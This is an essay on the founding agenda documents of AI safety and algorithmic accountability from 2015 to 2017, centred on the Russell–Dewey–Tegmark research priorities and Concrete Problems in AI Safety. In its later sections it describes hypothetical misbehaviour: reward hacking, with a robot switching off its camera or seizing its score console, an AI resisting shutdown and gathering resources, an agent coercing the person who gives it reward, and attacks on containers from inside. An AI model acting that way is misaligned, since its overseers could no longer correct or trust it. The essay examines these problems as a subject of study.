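# Founding Agenda Documents of AI Safety and Algorithmic Accountability, 2015–2017, and the Boundaries They Drew

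## Two groups of researchers and the documents that set their agendas

AI safety and algorithmic accountability are two fields of research on the harm that computer systems can do to people. AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent AI systems, including very capable future ones, from causing harm by behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Algorithmic accountability researchers study the duty of people who build or use an algorithm to report, explain and justify its decisions, and to repair the harm it does. Both fields were young and small in 2014. Between January 2015 and October 2017, their members published seven agenda documents, texts in which authors tell a research community which problems deserve work. Each document has a scope, the set of problems its authors included in their agenda.

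### Machine learning, objectives and scores

Most of the systems that worried either group rely on machine learning. A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand has to list the suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer gives the computer thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the computer finds the patterns that go with each mark. Writers on the accountability side often put "big data" in their titles instead of "machine learning." Narayanan (2017), in *Annotated reading list for COS 597E*, told students that several of these writers chose the phrase for a broad audience but meant machine learning.

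An objective function is the formal quantity that training pushes up or down. For the spam filter, it could be the number of training messages the filter sorts wrongly. The computer improves that number whether or not it matches what the designer wanted. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) takes an example from a standard textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its own container. The designer should have made a clean floor the objective, because the best way to clean up as much dirt as possible is to dump it on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

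In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error instead of from labeled examples. It acts, receives a reward that depends on the results, and gradually favors the actions that led to higher rewards. A program can learn a video game this way by playing it many thousands of times with the score as its reward.

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for the chance that a defendant will be arrested again before trial. Someone then has to choose a cutoff. If a court that detains everyone who scores 8 or more lowers the cutoff to 6, it will detain more people who would have been arrested again, but also more who would not. Diakopoulos argued in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* that designers can tune a classifier to make fewer errors of one type only by accepting more of the other, so the tuning is a value judgment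 about whose interests come first. One of his cases is a Boston man whose driver's license a system wrongly classified as fraudulent, leaving him unable to work until the matter was resolved.

### People worried about advanced AI in 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Its researchers at first worked on the ethics of human enhancement, among other topics, and AI became a major focus only later. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history written as the institute closed, Bostrom started a book in 2009 on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller after it came out in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong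 in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein opens with Bostrom's description of the systems in question as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose core goal was to help create a research field devoted to getting good outcomes from future AI agents with very general abilities. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by the following March, about $1.24 million in contributions, and 14 technical papers and reports, many of them on mathematical logic and decision theory.

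FHI and MIRI together made up nearly all of the field that called itself AI safety. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts their joint spending in 2014 at $1.75 million and finds almost no AI safety work elsewhere. The estimate is rough, and it depends on which work is labelled AI safety. Machine learning researchers had already written a good deal on robustness and on how a system can explore its surroundings safely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) acknowledges and reviews that literature, but few of those researchers would have been counted as working on "AI safety".

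Public attention grew much faster than the research staff. MIRI cut back its outreach in 2014, but interest in its core concerns still rose sharply. It credited most of the rise to Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and two newer organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

### People worried about data-driven decisions in 2014

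The other group started from a government report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, which came out of a 90-day review that President Obama ordered at the beginning of 2014. The report warned that decisions based on big data could have discriminatory effects even when nobody intended them, and it called for more technical expertise to stop such discrimination. In May 2016 the White House published a second report, on algorithmic systems and civil rights.

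Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas took up the call by running a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, the first in the series known as FAT/ML. It was attached to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Hardt and Barocas's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* listed commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas of concern. The conference's page, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, records the technical questions they put to the field: whether a classifier can stay accurate while its makers remove discriminatory bias, which formal properties would count as fairness, and whether anyone can test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy.

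The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended the Montreal workshop and described it on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She had left a technology company in 2011 to study these questions, when, as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about them. She was delighted to find people from law, computer science and policy in one room. The workshop lasted a day, whereas FHI and MIRI employed people to work on their problem full time.

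Barocas was also working with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst on *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the California Law Review published in 2016. In US discrimination law, a rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but leaves one social group worse off, whether or not anyone meant it to. Barocas and Selbst argued that machine learning can have this effect when it learns from biased records. For example, if a firm's managers rarely promoted women, a hiring tool trained on the firm's promotion history may rate women lower, even if no programmer intended it.

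Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that existing oversight failed to catch such things because methods for governing human decision-makers do not carry over well to automated ones. A credit application, for example, may include the applicant's gender, and an address from which one can guess race or religion. The law bars the lender from basing its decision on much of this information, but an outsider who sees one application and its result cannot tell whether the software used it. Running a large and varied set of applications through the system can expose some kinds of discrimination. Kroll and colleagues thought that neither such tests nor publishing the source code would be enough, and wanted engineers to design systems for accountability from the start.

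### Seven documents, January 2015 to October 2017

- 11 January 2015: an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. It came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute had convened in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by the time of CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduces the text. The letter's readers were AI researchers at large. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted it in AI Magazine at the end of the year.

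- 23 January 2015: the date of the last update to the research priorities that accompanied the letter. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted them, with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah. They wrote for researchers in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science.

- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper by six authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues wrote for machine learning researchers and chose problems on which experiments could begin at once.

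- 2016, following a symposium on 7 July: the first AI Now report. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google co-chaired the symposium, which the White House and New York University's Information Law Institute presented jointly. As NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* describes it, academics, policymakers and industry leaders discussed decisions due in the next five to ten years.

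- Second half of 2016: the FAT/ML principles, by 13 authors, for "developers and product managers". Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, left them undated. The best clue is an article of 17 November 2016, Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016), in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*. An extract in The Living Library has the pair explaining that they and some colleagues had worked on the principles "over the past several months".

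- Early 2017: seven principles from the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) dates a joint statement with the society's European council to 25 May. The principles reprinted in American Scientist (2017) include duties for institutions, such as routine tests for discriminatory harm.

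- 18 October 2017: the second AI Now report, by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), in *AI Now 2017 Report*, with Selbst and Barocas as editors. The announcement by the AI Now Institute (2017) presents ten recommendations, some for public institutions such as courts and welfare agencies and some for the AI industry.

A few names recur within each group. Dewey went from FHI to drafting the research priorities. Barocas organised the 2014 workshop, helped write the FAT/ML principles and edited the 2017 report. The two groups also shared employers, so their agendas did not divide companies from their critics. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of whom worked at Google, where Whittaker had founded a research group. Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research, signed the open letter while Crawford was a principal researcher there.

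### How a text sets a boundary

Amodei and colleagues drew a boundary by defining an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of an AI system. A thief's use of a working system to break into a bank falls outside that definition because the thief intends the harm. A definition also covers every case that meets its conditions, including cases its writers may not have considered.

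A list of problems, unlike a definition, directs newcomers to particular work. It doesn't direct them to topics it omits, even those that fit the definition. How strictly a list excludes other topics depends on what its authors claim for it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warned twice that their list was not exhaustive, so a topic's absence from it is weak evidence that they thought the topic unimportant.

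Authors can also assign a problem to somebody else. Both safety institutes did this when describing their own work. MIRI granted that nearer-term AI systems raised their own technical challenges but chose to specialise in superintelligence, and Sandberg recalls an understanding at FHI that "many worthy topics may be best left to others". Amodei and colleagues declared strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turned to accidents as "another class of problem". Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues left privacy and experiments on people off their list because others had covered them well. This kind of boundary is the easiest to study because the writers acknowledge the problem and say something about who should deal with it. It can also conflict with a paper's definition of its subject. A hiring tool that marks women down by mistake looks like unintended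 harm from poor design, yet *Concrete Problems* lists fairness among the related topics outside its main subject.

Omissions are the hardest to interpret. The open letter does not mention discrimination, but it is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the research priorities, where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark raised the possibility that income gaps from automation would fall along lines of race, class and gender. Someone who read only the letter would misjudge the group's views. The FAT/ML principles do not discuss machines that might one day surpass people. The group that wrote them may have thought such machines unlikely, or may simply have seen no use for the topic in advice to a product manager preparing a launch.

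That last difficulty affects every comparison among the seven documents because they are different kinds of text. An open letter has to be general enough for people with quite different views to sign, while a research paper has room for definitions, references and proposed experiments. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues kept some of their terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would apply widely, so it would be unfair to fault them for being vaguer than Amodei and colleagues. They and the ACM council were also telling practitioners how to behave, which sets a research agenda only indirectly. For example, an engineer who must report error rates for each social group needs methods for doing so, and someone has to develop them. The AI Now reports grew out of a symposium on social and economic policy, so readers should expect recommendations to governments rather than equations.

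## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

The open letter of January 2015 is four paragraphs long. Its signers described steady progress in AI, suggested that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They referred readers to an attached 12-page document, which Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had drafted, for examples of such research. The letter and the attachment have almost the same title, and reporters mixed them up from the start. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) credited the letter with three concerns that come from the attachment: weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for driverless cars and loss of control over AI.

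### The Puerto Rico conference

Both texts came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, organised it with support from CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers barred the media and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly.

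After a morning of overview talks, the participants spent a session on each of four topics: the economic impact of AI, how and when someone might create human-level AI, the "intelligence explosion", and the law and ethics of autonomous systems. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and ends up far more intelligent than people. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark covered economics, law and the intelligence explosion in their document. They also reused a joke from the programme, which was that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the US, car makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. They changed the figures to 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits.

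Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that roughly 70 people attended the meeting. Economists, legal scholars, philosophers and computer scientists came, but no session dealt with discrimination. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas had run the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal three weeks earlier, and the Future of Life Institute names neither of them in the group photograph.

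The letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, was public by 11 January 2015, when CSER reproduced the full text, although its web page now wrongly gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date. Statt (2015) reported the next day in CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* that the institute had issued it on Sunday, 11 January. One participant recalled, in a note posted by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), that the letter had circulated at the conference. Russell drafted it and signed first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The January version of the document attached to the letter was last updated on the 23rd, after many people had signed, and AI Magazine published a further revision on 31 December.

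The early signers disagreed about a great deal. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, as printed in AI Magazine, lists Russell and the president of the main professional association for AI first. It also lists all three founders of DeepMind, the neural network researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom, and several people from MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, then graduate students, signed too, and helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year. The number of signers grew from about 70 to nearly 7,000 by the time the magazine went to press, and is now 11,251. Anyone could sign online, so the later totals are weak evidence of what experts thought.

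### Jobs, cars, weapons and privacy

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided their list into short-term and long-term priorities and began with the economy. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and research on policies to help people who lost out, such as retraining, tax changes and a basic income. They distinguished unemployment from leisure and asked what had allowed some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar, to live well without working. They also suspected that GDP per person would become a poor measure of how well a heavily automated economy was doing.

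Another item in the economic part covers finance, insurance and consumer markets, which AI could disrupt by learning to predict how people and markets behave. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked which markets would change. Accountability researchers were interested in some of the same industries for much the same reason, but they asked what happened to the people whose behavior the companies predicted.

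"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its items on law and ethics with liability for self-driving cars and drones. It then asks how a vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage, and whether national standards should govern such trade-offs. On autonomous weapons, it asks whether they could comply with humanitarian law, whether a ban could be enforced, and what "meaningful human control" over a weapon would mean. The privacy item concerns the ability of AI systems to interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails. The last item asks what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI.

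### Four ways to make a system robust

The third group of short-term priorities is for computer scientists. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided it into four areas by how a system can fail, and gave most of them a question that an engineer might ask. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. Control means making sure that people can still intervene once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

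Engineers had already verified some ordinary software. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify. An ordinary program runs on a machine whose workings the programmer knows, but the designer of a robot knows only part of the environment it will work in. If the robot also learns, the available guarantees are statistical, typically that the error in what it has learned is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that such results mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, and that even there a useful guarantee requires a prohibitive number of examples.

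A proof about an AI system depends on assumptions about the world. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Russell gave Quanta Magazine the example of air traffic control, where the requirement ψ is that no airplanes collide. The engineer can't describe real airplanes exactly, so φ is a very cautious description, for instance that they accelerate only within certain limits. The theorem holds as long as real airplanes stay within those limits.

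A system with such a proof can still fail in two ways. The assumption φ may be false because a real airplane does something outside the limits, and then nothing guarantees that the behavior meets ψ. Or ψ itself may be the wrong requirement, so that the system satisfies it and still behaves badly, like the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again.

The two failures can also combine, when a system does harm because it satisfies ψ in a world where φ is false. Suppose an engineer corrects the vacuum cleaner's requirement to a clean floor and assumes that everything on the floor is dirt. If someone has dropped a necklace, the robot will meet the requirement by sucking it up. The same requirement would have done no damage if there had been only dirt on the floor.

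An engineer can't prove that satisfying ψ leads to good results without a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable", which nobody has. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark observed that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. They concluded that people first have to decide what good behavior means in each area of use, and that ethicists and computer scientists would have to work together on this, partly because a moral rule is of little use to a car that can't compute it in time.

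The short-term proposals on security and control in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" are more conventional. Verified software would have fewer of the flaws that attackers exploit, although a proof protects a system only as far as its assumptions hold. Researchers could use machine learning to detect intrusions and analyze malicious software. For control, the paper uses automated vehicles as the test case, since a car has to hand control to its driver and take it back safely. It also raises the question of which decisions in a team of people and computers most need human judgment.

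### The same four problems with more capable machines

The long-term priorities concern systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark didn't predict that anyone would build one, but argued that any more than negligible chance justified a modest investment, just as homeowners insure against a fire that will probably never happen. To show that the chance was more than negligible, they cited overconfident experts such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is thin support, because a few famous mistakes don't show how often confident experts are wrong, but they were using it to argue only for a modest investment.

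Verification gets harder if a system can rewrite itself. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of sufficient power can't prove its own consistency. A program that reasons within such a system therefore has no straightforward way to prove that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left open whether researchers could get around the problem.

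Under validity, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists the questions of how a concept learned by a machine would carry over to radically new situations and how a machine could acquire human values. Nobody can write those values out in full. Even translating a body of law literally into a machine's objective was far beyond the methods of the time, and it would have worked badly because legislators rely on people to apply the law flexibly. If a machine is instead rewarded for good results, a capable system might take control of the reward signal. Stuart Russell told Quanta Magazine that DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, could not do this because it could act only inside the game. A robot able to reach the console could change the score directly, and it is harder to prove that it never will.

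Russell's preferred approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior. For example, a household robot that observes its owner get up, grind coffee beans and then look happy should infer that the owner likes coffee in the morning.

The long-term security item covers "containers", closed environments for AI systems that might misbehave elsewhere. An attack may come from the contained system itself as well as from outsiders. The control items start from the argument that a system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or otherwise stopped. By similar reasoning, it has a reason to gather resources, whatever the task is. The authors proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off or changed, and on goals of limited scope.

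"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the intelligence explosion last, quoting an earlier panel of AI researchers who were skeptical of the idea overall but thought more research on understanding complex systems would be valuable.

### No item on discrimination

The research priorities range from the tax system to Gödel's theorem, but none concerns discrimination by algorithms. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mention race, class and gender together only once, in a warning about automation and income gaps in their discussion of jobs. That warning concerns people who lose wages when machines do their work, so it wouldn't cover a hiring tool that marks down a woman's application.

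The sentence on race, class and gender is the same in the January and December versions of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, although the authors revised other passages in between, so lack of time doesn't explain the gap. In January, for example, they asked how responsibility for the acts of autonomous weapons should "be distributed". In December they asked how it could stay with specific human actors, and whether oppressors or terrorists would favor such weapons. The White House had warned in 2014 about discriminatory effects of big data, so the subject was already public when they wrote the first version.

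On the other hand, the document presents its list only as a set of examples, and discrimination fits easily into its scheme. Suppose a bank requires its software to predict as accurately as possible who will repay a loan, and the software meets the requirement partly by using home addresses in a way that tracks race. If the bank never wanted that, it has written the wrong requirement ψ, as in the vacuum cleaner example. But little in the document would have led a computer scientist to the bank example, and the scheme doesn't help if the bank is content with the result.

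### Who "we" are

The bank example complicates the letter's best-known phrase, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Neither text defines "we", and its meaning shifts between passages. In the robustness questions, the speaker is an engineer ("Did I build the right system?"). In the passage on switching a system off, "we" means whoever is in charge of it. Where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss aligning AI with "our own values and preferences", they seem to mean people in general.

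The differences hardly matter for a vacuum cleaner, because the engineer, the owner and the neighbors all want the floor clean. But a bank and a loan applicant want different things, and software can do exactly what the bank wants, with every property proved, and still treat the applicant unfairly. Being "robust" in the letter's sense therefore does not protect the applicant. Being "beneficial" might, since in the letter that meant beneficial to society, but most of the proposed technical work was on getting a system to reliably follow its specification or its operators' wishes.

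When Quanta Magazine asked Russell about differences in human values, he called them "an intrinsic problem". He suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, though that could be difficult. He also expected companies to have a strong commercial reason to get values right. If a household robot cooked the family cat because the fridge was empty and the children were hungry, people would stop buying household robots. That incentive works when the customer is the one harmed, but a rejected loan applicant didn't buy the bank's software and can't punish its maker by switching to another product.

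Russell later gave a fuller answer. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes a passage from Russell's 2019 book in which Russell rejects installing one set of values, his own or anyone else's, in a machine. By values he means preferences, even which pizza somebody likes. A machine could in principle learn a separate model of the preferences of every person on Earth and account for the uncertainty in its predictions. When Gardels objected that cultures disagree, Russell replied that a machine could maximize the sum of everyone's utility. Choices affecting people with conflicting preferences would need trade-offs, whoever made them.

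On this account, "we" means everybody, which is clearer than the letter's answer. Someone still has to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and Russell set a limit when he said that a right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing. The proposal also describes how future machines should work, while a bank that buys scoring software today has no obligation to weigh the applicant's preferences equally with its own.

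### Headlines, and the charge of being "anti-AI"

Reporters mostly wrote about a different "we", humanity as a whole. CNET's headline described experts as protecting mankind from machines, and Statt wrote that they were working to prevent the worst outcomes when machines became smarter than people. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* mentioned unemployment but ended with Stephen Hawking's warning from the previous month that AI could "spell the end of the human race." The letter contained no such warning and no pledge to rein in research.

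Popular Science attacked this coverage within days. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to both texts, told the magazine that the letter's purpose was to calm the hysteria and bring up near-term concerns. He said of superintelligence that "it's not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else. The magazine's own example of a near-term concern was a mortgage company whose software violates an applicant's privacy by digging too deep into their data, but the article did not mention discrimination.

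Selman's account is incomplete because other signers were much more worried than he was. Popular Science updated its article when Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and spoke of outcomes from which civilization might not recover. The writer conceded that the article had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The letter had to leave open which danger came first so that both Selman and Musk could sign it.

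Readers in the field found the letter mild. The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015) called it a "rather modest letter" and judged most of its priorities reasonable. In the newsletter's poll of a little over 70 students, staff, alumni and associates of the university's AI institute, about a third expected AI to threaten human existence at some point, while two thirds thought research on possible harm to society was worth funding. The editors admitted that the poll was unscientific, but it suggests that many people could support the agenda without sharing the fear in the headlines. Bloomberg Law's *HILL TECH & CYBER BRIEFING* (2023) described the 2015 texts as "predominantly upbeat" compared with the letter that the same institute published in March 2023.

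Some critics nevertheless took the agenda for an attack on AI. In the December version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark added that people had called it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They didn't name the critics. The same month, Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, published a report that called supporters of the agenda Luddites and "AI detractors". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered on 24 December that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda, and that they wanted AI research to continue. They argued that research might slow down anyway if systems got out of control and the public lost confidence. AI Magazine published the priorities a week after this exchange, so the complaint probably referred to earlier critics.

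Ryan Calo, a law professor who had signed the letter, came to the opposite worry, that fears about the future impact of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) lists him among the researchers who gave substantial input to the priorities, which cite his proposal for a federal robotics commission. He and Kate Crawford, the co-chair of the AI Now symposium, made the argument about distraction in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), a comment for the journal Nature that October. They had helped to organise four White House workshops where dozens of speakers described the promise of AI. Their argument was compatible with the 2015 document, which had included privacy, liability and jobs from the start, because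 Calo was objecting to which of its concerns researchers had chosen to take up.

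## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

In June 2016, seventeen months after the open letter, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much narrower agenda than the research priorities of 2015. It describes five problems, all in machine learning, each with experiments that a researcher could have started that summer. The two agendas shared signatories and were also linked financially, since a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work. Amodei and colleagues credited the 2015 texts but noted that the research priorities had discussed accidents only briefly, among several other topics.

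### What counts as an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an accident as a case in which a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. Whether something was an accident therefore depends on how the outcome compares with what the designer intended. Harm that the designer foresaw and accepted is not an accident, regardless of who was hurt.

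"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective function, so the system does harm even if it learns perfectly from unlimited data. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, or could learn it by asking a person, but checking it often is impractical, so the system has to guess most of the time. And sometimes the objective is right but the system learns badly, because it has too little data, poorly chosen data or too simple a model of the world. The paper illustrates its five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

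| Problem | Where the design went wrong | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check often | Throw away a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers |
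| Safe exploration | Bad learning from a correct objective | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Bad learning from a correct objective | Use methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Sorting the problems this way helps engineers because the remedies differ. More training data might prevent the robot's mistakes on the factory floor, but it won't stop it from breaking the vase, since a robot with the wrong objective only gets better at pursuing it. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the list as comprehensive, though probably not exhaustive, and thought the problems mattered for both current and far more advanced systems.

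The scheme assumes that an investigator can trace an accident back to one faulty step. Many people who study industrial disasters doubt this. In 1984 Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that systems with many closely connected parts will sooner or later fail through combinations of events that their operators can't understand. Williams and Yampolskiy applied this theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). They called the 2016 paper a landmark but looked for risky properties of the whole system, such as how tightly its parts depend on one another, instead of a root cause. A cleaning robot with a good objective might still flood an office if a worn valve, a blocked drain and an absent caretaker coincided.

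Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. This supports the decision to focus on accidents, although they counted every incident without malice as an accident, not just those in which poor design caused harm.

### The vase and the penalty for change

A robot that earns its reward only for moving a box across a room might break a vase that stands in the way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a general penalty for changing the environment. Breaking furniture is a bad idea in almost any task, so a penalty that worked for a cleaning robot might also work for a painting robot.

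The simplest such penalty grows with the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. The direct route, through the vase, takes 5 seconds, and the detour takes 10. Without a penalty, the robot scores 9.5 points by breaking the vase and 9 by going around it, so it breaks the vase. If breaking the vase carries a 2-point penalty, the direct route scores only 7.5 and the robot takes the detour. Moving the box also adds a penalty, but it is the same on either route.

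Now somebody walks in and puts a coffee mug on the desk. This moves the room further from s₀, so the robot loses points for a change it didn't cause. If the mug also carries a 2-point penalty, the robot scores higher by removing it, as long as that takes less than 20 seconds. It would score equally well by stopping the person from putting the mug down. A robot with this penalty resists every change in the room, including changes that people make or that would have happened anyway.

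A better penalty compares the future in which the robot carries out its plan with one in which it follows a passive policy, such as standing still. Amodei and colleagues wrote this policy as π_null. The penalty still counts the vase, which is broken only in the first future, but not the mug, which is on the desk in both.

"Passive" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it, and the dropped box would then count as the harmless alternative in the comparison. Engineers could instead replace standing still with a policy they already know to be safe, even if it is slow, and look for improvements from there. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan does not change if the description contains only "fan: on", but it changes constantly if the description includes the position of the blades.

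A designer could also penalize the robot for getting into a position where it could easily do damage, for example by bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure, called empowerment, is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Penalizing empowerment could also lead the robot to smash a vase now so that it can't break it later.

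The last complication, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, is that a side effect is only bad if somebody minds it. The aim is therefore to avoid negative externalities, economists' term for harms to people outside a transaction. A rejected loan applicant suffers a harm of that kind. In the method they cited, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. The setup includes only one human, so the question of whose goals should prevail doesn't arise. They also conceded that practical systems of this kind were a long way off.

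### Closing its eyes

The designer of a cleaning robot wants to reward it for a clean office, but the robot can't measure cleanliness directly. The designer instead rewards it when its camera shows no mess, which works until the robot learns that it can get the same reward by turning the camera off.

Rewards can go wrong in several other ways. A designer may notice that robots that clean more also use more bleach, and so reward a robot for using bleach. The robot then gets the most reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In online advertising, a program that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, so an ad that gets a brief burst of clicks becomes permanently dominant. Amodei and colleagues also described an experiment in which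 an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that these mistakes have common causes that researchers can work on, such as a limited view of the world, and are not just errors by individual designers who should choose better objectives. The paper suggested about ten approaches and acknowledged weaknesses in many of them. Capping the total reward would remove the incentive for some bizarre, high-reward strategies, but a robot with its eyes shut could collect a capped reward as easily as an uncapped one. A designer could also leave a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and shut the robot down if it used the loophole, but a capable enough agent might recognize the trap, avoid it and misbehave somewhere less obvious.

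The problem is most troubling when a person provides the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions this in only one sentence, but it is close to what Bostrom and MIRI feared from very capable machines.

### Asking too often and trying too much

The best judge of a cleaning job might be an owner who has spent several hours inspecting the office. No owner will do that thousands of times, so in training the robot has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. Relying on these signs makes the other problems worse, because a dirt sensor won't detect the missing vase or the mess in the closet that a careful inspector would notice.

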